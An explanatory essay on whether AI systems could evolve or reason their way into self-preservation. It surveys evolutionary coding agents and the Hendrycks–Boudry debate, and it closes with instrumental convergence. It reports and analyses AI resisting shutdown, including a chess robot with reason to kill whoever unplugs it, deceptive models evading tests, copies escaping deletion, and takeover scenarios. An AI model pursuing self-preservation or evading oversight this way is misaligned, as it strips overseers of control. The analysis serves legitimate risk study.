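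The medium has also contained citrate from the beginning, but *E. coli* normally cannot feed on it when oxygen is present. A bacterium that could would have a large supply of food to itself. Only one of the 12 populations evolved this ability, and it took more than 30,000 generations. When Lenski's team restarted that population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again mainly from later samples, so it probably depended on earlier mutations. Generations were short and the ability was a large advantage, but the right combination of mutations was rare.

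The experiment also showed that the fittest variant at a given time doesn't always prevail in the long run. *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* describes two strains from one flask. One was 6.3 per cent fitter, but a breeder who always kept only the fittest would have discarded the strain that eventually took over. Researchers let random clones of both strains evolve separately for 883 generations, about four months. By then the strain that had started behind was 2.1 per cent fitter, and this happened consistently across repetitions.

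### What software adds

*E. coli* gets new variants from copying errors, most of which are harmful or have no effect. Older evolutionary software also changed programs more or less at random, following rules that a programmer had written in advance. A language model can instead read a program, identify a weakness and propose a change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes the language models in Evolution through Large Models, an early system of this kind, as "intelligent mutation operators". Many of a language model's proposals still fail, but fewer than with random changes. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which was built around small language models, used millions of proposals, while its successor AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. The two systems differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of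 better models.

A program can also pass on everything it has worked out, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he built at the forge. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), each program spends about five hours searching for a better solution to a mathematical problem, and its offspring start from the best solution it found. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* cites such inheritance, along with improvement by design, as a reason AI could evolve faster than organisms.

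Useful parts can also move between lineages. Many bacteria exchange genes in nature, but those in Lenski's flasks do not. If two useful mutations arise in different cells of one flask, the descendants of those cells compete, and one of the mutations may disappear. Programmers can add two improvements to the same program in one afternoon if the improvements work together.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve makes use of all this to improve computer programs. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs any candidate and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats these steps:

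1. It draws a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with several others as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and instructions for the language model.
3. The model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage to find and a passage to put in its place.
4. The system applies the edits to the parent, which produces a child.
5. It tests the child, usually on easy cases first, and drops a poor candidate before the expensive tests.
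6. It stores the child and its scores in the database, which preserves variety as well as high scores.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous record, which had stood for 56 years. Novikov and colleagues also tried the system on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent. At Google, it found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. It also achieved a 23 per cent speedup in a component used to train Gemini, the language model on which AlphaEvolve runs. That shortened Gemini's training by only 1 per cent, but the system did in days what would have taken engineers months.

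Both selection and the model's skill contributed to these results. When the researchers gave the model the same starting program every time, instead of letting it build on earlier successes, the results were clearly worse. The model itself does not evolve here. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve with TTT-Discover, which also adjusts the model's parameters to the problem.

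Computing time limits how fast software can evolve. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. Many machines can test different candidates at once, but they can't test a child before it exists. The improvements to the matrix program took 15 mutations. If 15 successive mutations each needed a five-hour test, they would take at least 75 hours, however many machines were available.

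The human part of the work can also be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Even so, such systems are spreading. Tamulevičius, an engineer at Google, has announced that AlphaEvolve is generally available to the company's cloud customers, and *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) lists similar systems from March 2026, including CodeEvolve, EvoX and KernelFoundry.

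### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a program evolve by editing its own code. The program is a coding agent, which uses a language model to write and repair software. Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier proposed the Gödel machine, an AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

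A run starts with one simple agent in an archive. The system picks a parent from the archive, and another language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one improvement, such as a tool for replacing a few lines of a file rather than the whole file. The parent then makes this change to its own code to produce a child, which attempts 10 programming tasks. The system discards the child if it can no longer edit code. Otherwise, the child joins the archive and attempts 50 more tasks, and the most promising agents attempt a further 140. The run ends after 80 rounds.

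Selection is much stronger here than in the example with *s* = 0.01. Under the formula for choosing parents, an agent that solves half the tasks is about ten times as likely to be picked as one that solves a fifth, if both have the same number of working children. Each new working child reduces an agent's chance of being picked again, so less explored lineages also get picked.

The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test made from real software faults, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Three variations of the procedure did worse on SWE-bench, reaching 23 per cent when the system kept only the latest agent, 39 per cent when the original agent made all the changes, and 39.7 per cent when the system always chose the best agent as the parent. The best agent's lineage twice dropped in score before rising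 again, so it was useful to keep variants that looked inferior, as in Lenski's flasks.

These improvements were in the agents' tools and working methods, since the language model's parameters stayed fixed. They also helped when Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer model, which scored 19 per cent in the starting agent and 59.5 per cent in the best evolved one. Only about half of all child agents could still edit code, even though a language model had designed each change. The run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, or roughly four hours and $275 per agent.

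Later systems have changed how parents are chosen and what the agents can edit. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by the performance of all its descendants, because an agent that scores well may not produce good offspring. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which "evolves" by rewriting its own tools while it works on a task. This is closer to learning than to natural selection, because it involves a single agent changing itself, not a population.

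The original Darwin Gödel Machine decided what to improve using a fixed procedure that people had designed for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure editable as well. In one experiment, the agents had to predict which research papers a conference had accepted, and their accuracy on new papers rose from 0 to 71 per cent. The starting score of zero exaggerates the gain, because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. The agents also developed ways of remembering earlier attempts and tracking their results, which later helped them produce better agents for grading mathematics. On coding, the new system did about as well as the old one.

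If a system keeps getting better at improving itself, its progress could in principle accelerate. No population of bacteria has been seen to keep accelerating for long. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not yet establish such acceleration. The language model, tasks and scoring rules stayed fixed in their experiments, so any acceleration could only have come from the code around the model.

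### What testing and training cost

A program may copy itself in a second, but if someone has to test each copy before it can reproduce, a generation lasts at least as long as the test. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, whereas 60 Polyglot tasks with a cheaper model cost about $5. At $350 per agent, testing a population of one million would cost $350 million per generation, or $14 billion for the 40 generations needed in the fast case above. This is why real systems test dozens or thousands of variants rather than millions. Some traits would also take a long time to test at any price. A breeder who wants an assistant that stays reliable for a year needs either a year-long test or a good short-term substitute.

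Evolving the language model itself would be much more expensive than evolving the code around it. Zhang and colleagues left this for later work because training such models requires so much computing. If one training run cost $100 million, for example, a population of only ten models would cost $1 billion per generation, and 40 generations would cost $40 billion. Developers can make smaller changes to an existing model for far less, but they explore fewer possibilities that way.

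Testing slows evolution less when nobody has to evaluate each program. In the earlier server example, the nightly deletion decided which programs survived. Self-copying programs in simulators such as Tierra and Avida also evolve without anyone evaluating them. Each copy still needs memory and processing time, and a large neural network needs far more of both than a short program, so the one-second generation in the table is realistic only for small programs.

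Repeating the evolution of animal intelligence from the beginning would take vastly more computation. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the amount in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They considered simulating about 10²⁵ neurons, roughly the number in the world's insects, over a billion years of evolution. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 calculations for each simulated second. To finish in one year, a computer would have to perform 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ calculations per second, which is 10¹⁹ times as many as a supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ per second. Their estimates range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ calculations per second, depending largely on how detailed the simulated neurons are, and leave out the computation needed to simulate bodies and an environment.

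Engineers would not have to copy evolution so literally. Natural selection also shaped digestion, immunity and many other traits that have little to do with intelligence, whereas a programmer can select for intelligence directly. Shulman and Bostrom thought this could save a great deal of computation, but it is hard to say how much. They also warned against concluding that intelligence evolves easily because it evolved on Earth. Anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves must live on a planet where it did, even if it fails to evolve on almost every other planet.

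The estimate is less relevant to survival drives than to human-level intelligence. A fruit fly avoids danger and looks for food with fewer than 200,000 neurons, so a simple tendency toward self-protection might need far less computation than a human mind, if something selects for it.

### Why speed towards a benchmark doesn't produce a drive

These systems gained only traits that helped a variant get copied. If a variant's disposition to protect itself has no effect on how many copies it leaves, *s* is 0 and the formula 2 ln(*N*)/*s* gives no finite time. The disposition can still spread by luck through a population of one million, but the chance is one in a million. When this happens, it takes about two million generations on average, or 23 days at one second per generation.

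If the disposition lowers the score, perhaps because the program spends time guarding itself instead of working, *s* is negative and selection removes the disposition. Shorter generations make it disappear sooner. All 12 of Lenski's populations lost the ability to feed on ribose, a sugar absent from their flasks, within 2,000 generations, partly because the mutations that destroyed this ability were common and slightly beneficial.

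AlphaEvolve's results can closely follow the test used to score them. In one experiment in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), researchers asked it for a construction that would work for every whole number *n*, but scored its programs only when *n* was a perfect square, such as 4, 9 or 16. It found programs that gave the best possible answer for all perfect squares. The researchers plotted one program's results for other numbers, and it was optimal for only some of them.

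Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, makes a similar point about chess programs. People have spent decades selecting them for playing strength, and they now far surpass the best human players but have not become harder to control. He also notes that people chose the benchmarks for the Darwin Gödel Machine, so its agents are still domesticated. Chess programs are an easy case, however, because they act only on the board, where resisting their owners could not win them a game.

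Selecting coding agents for one trait can also favour another. Suppose a benchmark consists of tasks that last many hours, and agents that restart themselves after a crash finish more of them. Selection for high scores would then favour self-restarting, even if nobody wanted it. The Darwin Gödel Machine already selects for the ability to edit code as well as for high scores, since an agent that can't edit code leaves no offspring. That doesn't give the agents a drive to reproduce, because they make a modified copy only when the system prompts them to. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in their agents, but they warn that if a benchmark doesn't measure safety, repeated self-modification could amplify unwanted traits over generations.

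## Whether competition among AI systems amounts to natural selection

Researchers picked the tasks and scoring rules for AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, so they decided which programs would be copied and modified. For AI as a whole, that decision is spread among companies, armies and private users, who each choose which systems to buy, copy, modify or abandon, often under pressure from rivals. Hendrycks thinks these choices amount to natural selection, and that it will favour systems that spread in ways that harm people. His critics accept that AI systems vary, inherit traits and spread at different rates, but deny that this is enough to make the systems selfish.

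### Hendrycks's two premises

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* rests on two premises: natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" as a technical term for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour requires no bad intentions. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner, but they need no idea of fitness to do this. Similarly, an AI that takes over someone's job often counts as selfish, even if it has no concept of a person. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the word to any trait that expands AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. The definition therefore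 covers much more than a survival drive.

Hendrycks supports the first premise by arguing that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. AI systems will vary because an army, a hospital and an advertising agency need different things and will adapt models accordingly. They will inherit traits because developers modify earlier models, or at least reuse their data and training methods. And some systems will attract more users and imitators than others.

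Hendrycks adds that selection doesn't require copying, and cites a formula that George Price published in 1970. If variants keep a trait unchanged, the average value of the trait changes by the covariance between the trait and each variant's growth, divided by the average growth. In a made-up case, 100 offices use an assistant that is easy to switch off (score 0) and 100 use one that is awkward to switch off (score 1). A year later, 90 use the first and 110 use the second. The covariance is 0.05 and the average growth is 1, so the average score rises by 0.05, from 0.5 to 0.55, whether the assistants copied themselves or a company sold them.

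Hendrycks compares two systems to explain how self-preservation could spread. Operators are more likely to shut down a system that is easy to deactivate than one their daily work depends on, so the second kind lasts longer without having to resist shutdown. But customers may avoid a product they can't get rid of, in which case the same trait would reduce its sales.

Hendrycks argues that competition supplies the selection pressure. In his example, one firm tells its AI never to break the law, while a less responsible firm tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options and will generally outperform the first. He expects firms and countries that refuse to hand decisions to such systems to lose to rivals that do. He also expects human checks to disappear gradually, because the checks will look like a waste of money after months without a mistake.

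As evidence that competition already erodes safety, he describes how AI has changed since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. Engineers could inspect Deep Blue's rules, but AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, was harder to understand. Developers of language models have discovered some of their models' abilities only after release. This history shows that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence for selfishness, since a system can be hard to understand without having any tendency to protect itself.

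### Why copies might help each other but not people

The helpful birds and self-sacrificing bees described earlier seem to contradict the second premise. Hendrycks replies that the conditions under which animals evolved to help each other will not hold between advanced AI and people. Reciprocity lasts only while both partners have something to offer. If people can give back less than an AI loses by helping them, helping is not worthwhile for the AI, however likely they are to meet again.

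Kin selection would favour help among copies. Two copies of one model share all their parameters, so if their relatedness, *r*, is 1, Hamilton's rule favours any help that benefits the receiver more than it harms the giver. A copy should then give up its place on a server if that lets two others run. People don't share this inheritance with AI systems, so *r* is close to 0 and the rule favours no sacrifice for them. Hendrycks states the rule backwards, writing that the cost–benefit ratio must be greater than relatedness when it must be smaller, but his conclusion still holds under the correct rule.

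Relatedness in Hamilton's rule is relative to the rest of the population, so if every AI system were a copy of the same model, all would be equally helpful to each other and selection could not favour the more helpful ones. Copies could evolve to favour each other only if different lineages competed and the copies either could recognise their relatives or mostly dealt with them anyway.

This part of the argument also changes what we should expect a selfish AI to do. Hendrycks points out that an agent can spread its information by giving resources to its offspring or by sacrificing itself for relatives. An evolved AI might therefore accept deletion as readily as a skin cell dies, if other copies benefited. Natural selection among AI systems would favour traits that help a lineage persist, and would favour an individual copy resisting shutdown only when that helped the lineage.

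Hendrycks would not stake humanity's future on some people's hope that more intelligent systems will discover that harming people is wrong. He thinks this requires three things to be true: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems will act on them. He considers each possible, but a utilitarian AI, for example, might decide that replacing people with happier machines would produce more pleasure.

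Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, makes a simpler argument about competition. If two chatbots compete and one is slightly more self-interested, it will obtain more computing power, which will make it more capable and let it obtain still more. For example, if the two start equal and its computing power grows by 12 per cent a month while its rival's grows by 10 per cent, it will have nearly twice as much after three years.

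Hinton's argument requires only that some chatbots grow more than others, not that they be copied. But he starts with chatbots that already differ in self-interest and doesn't explain where that difference came from. Self-interest also won't rise above the winning chatbot's initial level unless new variants appear. And as long as companies decide which chatbots get computing power, self-interest helps a chatbot only if it influences their decision, for instance by making the chatbot more profitable.

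### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and his co-author, the philosopher Simon Friederich, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks changes what he means by natural selection. His first premise uses a definition broad enough to include dog breeding, while his evidence for the second comes from lions and cuckoos, which evolved without a breeder. Selection in the broad sense doesn't reliably produce selfishness, so Hendrycks needs the narrower sense, and he still has to show that AI is undergoing that kind of selection.

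To make this precise, Boudry and Friederich use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book, which places populations in a "Darwinian space" according to how closely they resemble the clearest cases of natural selection. One dimension is how faithfully individuals copy their traits. Another is whether small changes usually have small effects on fitness, and a third is how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Lenski's bacteria are a clear case. Empires are a marginal one, because they grow or shrink but do not clearly reproduce.

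AI differs from clear cases of natural selection in several ways. Companies copy ideas from competitors, so lines of descent mix. Engineers can also make large changes and partly predict their effects, whereas natural selection mostly works with small, undirected changes. Neither difference makes AI evolution slow or safe. Bacteria also exchange genes, which helps antibiotic resistance spread. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is who does the selecting, because people with foresight can choose traits that blind selection would eliminate.

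Domestication, which for them means human control of reproduction, comes in degrees. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are much more domesticated, since GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 multiplying on the internet. Something domesticated can still be dangerous. People bred some dogs to fight, and a weapon that an army had selected for killing would be domesticated in the same sense.

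Hendrycks anticipated this objection in an appendix. He argues that breeders under competitive pressure have little freedom, since they must choose what keeps them in business. In his view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection, even though people make every decision. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a firm can afford to choose the safer system.

Boudry and Friederich answer with examples from other industries. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers, regulators and courts punish companies for crashes. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

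These examples show that competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous, but Hendrycks's argument doesn't require that it always does. A plane crash is obvious, investigators can usually find its cause, and the victims include the airline's own customers. Buyers of an AI system have less reason to pay for safety if the harm it causes appears years later or falls on other people.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two other differences. AI has so many uses that regulators can't list the ways it might fail, as they can for a reactor, and engineers don't understand deep learning as well as they understand aircraft. But farmers selected crops for centuries without knowing about genes, and their selection still wasn't blind. It sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. Those potatoes were harmful without being selfish, so the example supports Boudry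 and Friederich's claim about motives but offers little reassurance about safety.

A more difficult case is an AI that understands how people select among systems and behaves well only to be selected. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain how selfishness evolved. This answers the claim that selection would create selfishness from nothing well. But a system could acquire an unwanted motive another way, such as by imitation, and selection might then fail to remove it.

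Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate models have an unwanted motive and 10 of those hide it. A test that catches the other 90 reduces the share of models with the motive from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. However, all the remaining models with the motive hide it, compared with a tenth before. If developers build the next generation from the models that passed, the same test will be less useful.

The disagreement is partly about what "selfish" means. Boudry and Friederich call an AI that understands its own situation selfish if its continued existence is one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. The office assistant that is awkward to switch off has no such goal, but Hendrycks would call it selfish because its design helps it spread to the detriment of its users. Both sides could be right about the assistant, but only Boudry and Friederich's conclusion would show whether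 machines acquire anything like an animal's survival drive.

### What training selects

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, questions whether AI systems are the right things to compare with organisms. In *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026), he argues that AI development selects parameters, architectures, training procedures and data according to how well they perform tasks. Organisms inherit their traits from ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce, whereas training does not select models for their own persistence.

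The table compares natural selection with gradient descent.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The make-up of a population | One set of parameters |
| Source of changes | Mutation and recombination | A calculated slope for each parameter |
| What increases or falls | The number of copies a variant leaves rises | The measured error falls |
| Effect of a failure | The variant leaves fewer copies or none | The error shows how to adjust the parameters |
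| Role of survival | A variant that dies early leaves no more copies | The program updates the parameters after good and bad answers alike |

Natural selection is mathematically similar to gradient descent. In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande showed that, under simplifying assumptions, a trait's average changes each generation by its heritable variance multiplied by the slope of the logarithm of average fitness. If the variance is 4 and the slope is 0.05, the average rises by 0.2. Gradient descent similarly calculates each change by multiplying a slope by a step size. Unlike natural selection, which stops when the heritable variance runs out, gradient descent needs no variation between individuals.

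The slopes also measure different things. If variants that avoid deletion leave more copies, the fitness slope favours avoiding deletion. When a model learns to predict text, the slope depends only on the probabilities it gave to the next words, so whether someone later deletes the model doesn't affect the calculation. Training can still produce self-protective behaviour if that behaviour reduces the error or increases the reward, as with the cleaning robot that learned to avoid its off switch.

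*The Resource Frame* allows for such exceptions, including self-preservation imitated from human text and designs that produce lasting goals. Drexler thinks these result from particular circumstances that engineers can change. In an animal, by contrast, survival and reproduction have shaped every ability.

Drexler also notes that many AI applications combine dozens of models, some of which run only for the duration of a task, leaving no single lasting entity that could have an interest in surviving. This matters less to Hendrycks's argument than it may seem, because selection can act on lineages of short-lived individuals, as it does with Lenski's bacteria, which last only hours before they divide. A set of parameters or a successful prompt can likewise spread from one short-lived system to another.

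His objection applies best to training. After training, developers choose among finished models and customers choose among products, so people do keep or discard whole systems. Drexler compares this with the breeding of domestic animals. He expects it to produce systems that are very good at pleasing people, with possibly catastrophic results, much as social media feeds that maximise attention can make users addicted. Hendrycks similarly warns that an AI can spread by appearing useful even if it isn't.

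Drexler and Hendrycks differ mainly in what they are trying to show. Drexler wants to show that some highly capable systems can remain under human direction, and a few workable designs are enough to do that. Hendrycks could accept that such designs exist and still worry that less restrained systems from other developers will outcompete them.

### A small model

The economist Tyler Cowen has asked people who warn about AI to put their arguments into a formal model. The very simple model below uses illustrative numbers to show what the dispute over selection depends on.

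Suppose each ordinary AI system leaves one copy per round on average, counting itself if it is still running. A variant with a self-preserving trait leaves 5 per cent more, but developers find and delete a fraction *d* of the variant's copies each round. The number of copies of the variant is therefore multiplied by 1.05(1 − *d*) per round. The variant spreads only if this factor is greater than 1, so *d* must be below 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8 per cent.

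If the trait also makes people use the system 10 per cent more, and use leads to copying, the multiplier becomes 1.05 × 1.10 × (1 − *d*) and the threshold rises to 13.4 per cent. In the next table, the variant starts as one system in a thousand.

| Effect of the trait on use | Deletion per round | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.050 | Half of all systems after 142 rounds |
| None | 3% | 1.019 | Half after 377 rounds |
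| None | 10% | 0.945 | Disappears |
| 10% more | 10% | 1.040 | Half after 178 rounds |
| 10% less | 0 | 0.945 | Disappears |

The 5 per cent advantage in copying supports Hendrycks's argument. Boudry and Friederich would deny that selfishness gives today's systems this advantage, since people do the copying. If the trait brings no advantage at all, even a tiny rate of deletion will eventually remove it.

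The effect on use could support either side of the argument. An assistant that becomes essential to an office, or charms its users, may spread despite frequent deletions. One that refuses instructions will annoy people, and it can disappear without any deletions, as the last row of the table shows. Records of which systems people keep using are better evidence here than analogies with dogs or lions.

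The later debate is mainly about the rate of deletion. A high and steady rate supports the view that developers can breed out unwanted traits, while a rate that falls as systems get better at hiding supports Hendrycks's argument. The length of a round also matters. If each round lasts a day, 377 rounds take about a year, but if each is a quarterly release, they take 94 years, and developers would have decades to notice the problem and delete more copies.

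### The exchange in PNAS

In 2026, Müller and colleagues asked in the journal PNAS when AI becomes "evolvable", meaning that its components, learning rules or conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They think this could be a more important threshold than human-level intelligence. Viruses and bacteria are a good reason to take the idea seriously, since they evolve around human defences without any intelligence.

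Unlike Hendrycks, Müller and colleagues don't say that market competition already amounts to blind selection. Their distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios brings them close to Boudry and Friederich. But they think the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring, and Boudry quotes their reasons at length in his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

Their main reason is that people select farm animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect who is in charge. People select AI for cognitive ability, and humans can control animals because they have more of it. Boudry answers that cognitive ability doesn't bring a wish to dominate, and points to chess programs. But Müller and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on ability creating that wish. Greater ability makes an unwanted motive harder to detect, whatever its source, which lowers *d* in the model.

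They also argue that no single breeder is in charge. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy and modify them. The company may have selected for docility, but online platforms may then select for the ability to attract attention, and criminals for the ability to attack computers. Boudry replies that selection by many breeders is still breeding. In the Middle Ages, thousands of people bred crops and dogs without a common plan, and their different aims produced many types. If someone breeds an AI to do harm, Boudry blames that person's intentions, as he would blame a tobacco company for an addictive cigarette.

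This answers the claim that decentralised selection is blind, but breeders with different aims can still need the same trait. Spammers and password thieves use software for different purposes, but both want it to be hard for security companies to remove. Breeders with harmful aims could therefore converge on persistence. This would still be domesticated evolution, since people would be choosing the trait, but the resulting systems would be well equipped to persist without breeders.

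Müller and colleagues' most distinctively evolutionary point is that if people try to delete evolving AI systems and miss some, the survivors will tend to be those best at escaping deletion. Antibiotics have favoured resistant bacteria in the same way. Boudry agrees that this would happen if AI systems began to reproduce in the wild.

The effect doesn't mean that weak containment is worse than none, or that all containment fails. Fast, thorough deletion leaves fewer opportunities for an undetectable lineage to evolve. Suppose 1,000 unauthorised copies each leave an average of 1.05 copies per round before deletion, and defenders delete 20 per cent. The population then shrinks by 16 per cent each round, and about 6,250 copies, counted once per round, will exist before it dies out. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of founding a lineage that defenders can't detect, the chance that at least one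 does is about 46 per cent. If defenders delete half the copies each round, the total falls to about 2,100 and the chance to 19 per cent.

Boudry also sent PNAS a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, which he says condenses his arguments in *What Does AI Want?*. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but thinks Müller and colleagues overstate how close it is. He attributes the apparent deception of current language models largely to their tendency to continue a story as its context suggests. For deception to evolve, deceptive systems would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations. At present, he says, companies retrain deceptive models, so deception puts a model at a disadvantage.

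In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour and may miss rare failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, for example, 10,000 tests have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the fault. A hundred million uses after release would produce about 100 such failures. This is a strong argument for caution about relying on tests, but it doesn't show that the fault helps the system spread, as it would have to for selection to favour it.

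They reply that it makes little difference whether a system learned to deceive through evolution or through training, because either way it can use deception to gain influence over people and perhaps the ability to replicate with variation. That would make the ecosystem scenario possible. They cite cases of AI systems copying themselves as a sign that this is near. But a population would evolve only if the copies also persisted, varied and passed on their differences.

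Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further than the principle by writing that the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Under the principle, people still have to decide which measures are worth their cost. It supports low-cost restrictions on self-replicating agents much more clearly than it supports a general halt to evolutionary methods.

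The two sides also disagreed about Müller and colleagues' warning of a "Wuhan moment" for AI, a comparison with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals over a very long time, whereas people have controlled AI evolution from the start. Müller and colleagues replied that they had instead meant that experts knew before the pandemic how an animal virus could reach people, and that stricter rules could have made this less likely. That is a reasonable case for regulating early, but it provides no estimate of how soon AI might begin to evolve on its own.

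### Humans and AI as one evolutionary unit

So far both sides have treated humans and AI as separate populations. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey considers whether the two could combine into a new unit that reproduces as a whole. Separate units have combined in this way several times in the history of life. The mitochondria that supply energy in human cells, for instance, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes people's growing dependence on AI as a possible early sign of a similar transition.

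In Rainey's scenario, people have AI devices whose contents pass to their children's devices. Selection could then act on the person and the AI together. A combination in which the AI helped its owner raise more children would spread, and an AI that harmed its owner would usually reduce its chance of being inherited.

This would align the interests of humans and AI, though not perfectly. Plants pass on mitochondria mainly through their seeds, and some species have evolved mitochondrial genes that stop the plant from making pollen. The transition would also be slow, because a human generation takes about 25 years. If a company sent the same update to everyone's device during that time, it would erase many of the inherited differences that selection depends on.

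Hendrycks considers a looser partnership, like that between corals and the algae living inside them. Corals shelter the algae and receive as much as 90 per cent of the organic material the algae produce. He doubts that people could offer advanced AI enough to sustain such an exchange. Developers could make AI systems depend on people to propagate, but he expects selection to favour systems that escaped this dependence. Rainey's scenario has the same weakness, since a system that could copy itself directly would not need to wait for its owner to have children.

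### What uncontrolled replication would change

All the participants in this debate think it would be dangerous to let AI systems copy themselves, vary and compete without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for that case, but add that very intelligent systems might plan their own successors, which would not be blind selection. Whether that would be safer depends on what the systems designed their successors to do.

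According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want humans to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. Boudry similarly thinks governments should probably ban agents that replicate on their own. He finds it plausible that some will eventually escape by accident or be released on purpose.

He disagrees about what would happen next. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and security software, in which neither side wins permanently and well-behaved AI systems help people hunt down the harmful ones. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, but admits that human hunters drove several large animal species to extinction. Müller and colleagues take the possible collapse of human society seriously enough to want restrictions before any AI system escapes.

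Researchers still disagree about how close that danger is. Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment", which would examine the whole system around a model, including how it replicates and what it passes on. It could distinguish a model that copies itself once in a test from a population of copies that survive, differ and multiply faster than people delete them.

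## Self-preservation as a means to a goal

A robot that nobody copies can still have a reason to protect itself if it has a goal and can foresee that it won't achieve that goal if someone switches it off. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will try to improve themselves, keep their goals unchanged, avoid harm and acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted". He also argued that systems which improve themselves will come to express their goals as a *utility function*, a formula that scores every possible outcome by how desirable it is. His *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) gives the example of a machine that can play either chess or checkers and needs some way to weigh one against the other.

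*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from the same company, applies the argument to a robot that values only playing and winning chess. An unplugged robot wins no games, so this one has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. This undermines the reassurance roboticists like to give nervous visitors, that they can always unplug a robot. If the robot expects a roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to kill him. Its utility function has no term for murder, so the murder itself doesn't affect how the robot rates a plan.

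Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general idea *instrumental convergence*. Some things would help an agent achieve many different final goals in many different situations, so he expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. His list of these things is close to Omohundro's. He combines instrumental convergence with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury and its young, and perhaps about its reputation, while an AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. The AI would still have a reason to stay in working order until it had finished counting.

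Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that a person feels and sometimes resists. Most adults file their tax returns, but nobody has a drive to do so. They file to avoid getting into trouble, and they would stop if the tax office closed. Self-preservation as a means to a goal likewise depends on circumstances, whereas a frightened deer runs whether or not its survival serves any further goal.

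Self-preservation as a means to a goal also needn't involve protecting a particular body. If a software agent can copy itself, deleting it may not set back its goal as long as a copy with the same goal keeps running. Bostrom therefore thinks that keeping its goals would matter more to such an agent than keeping any one copy running.

### How much it is worth to stay on

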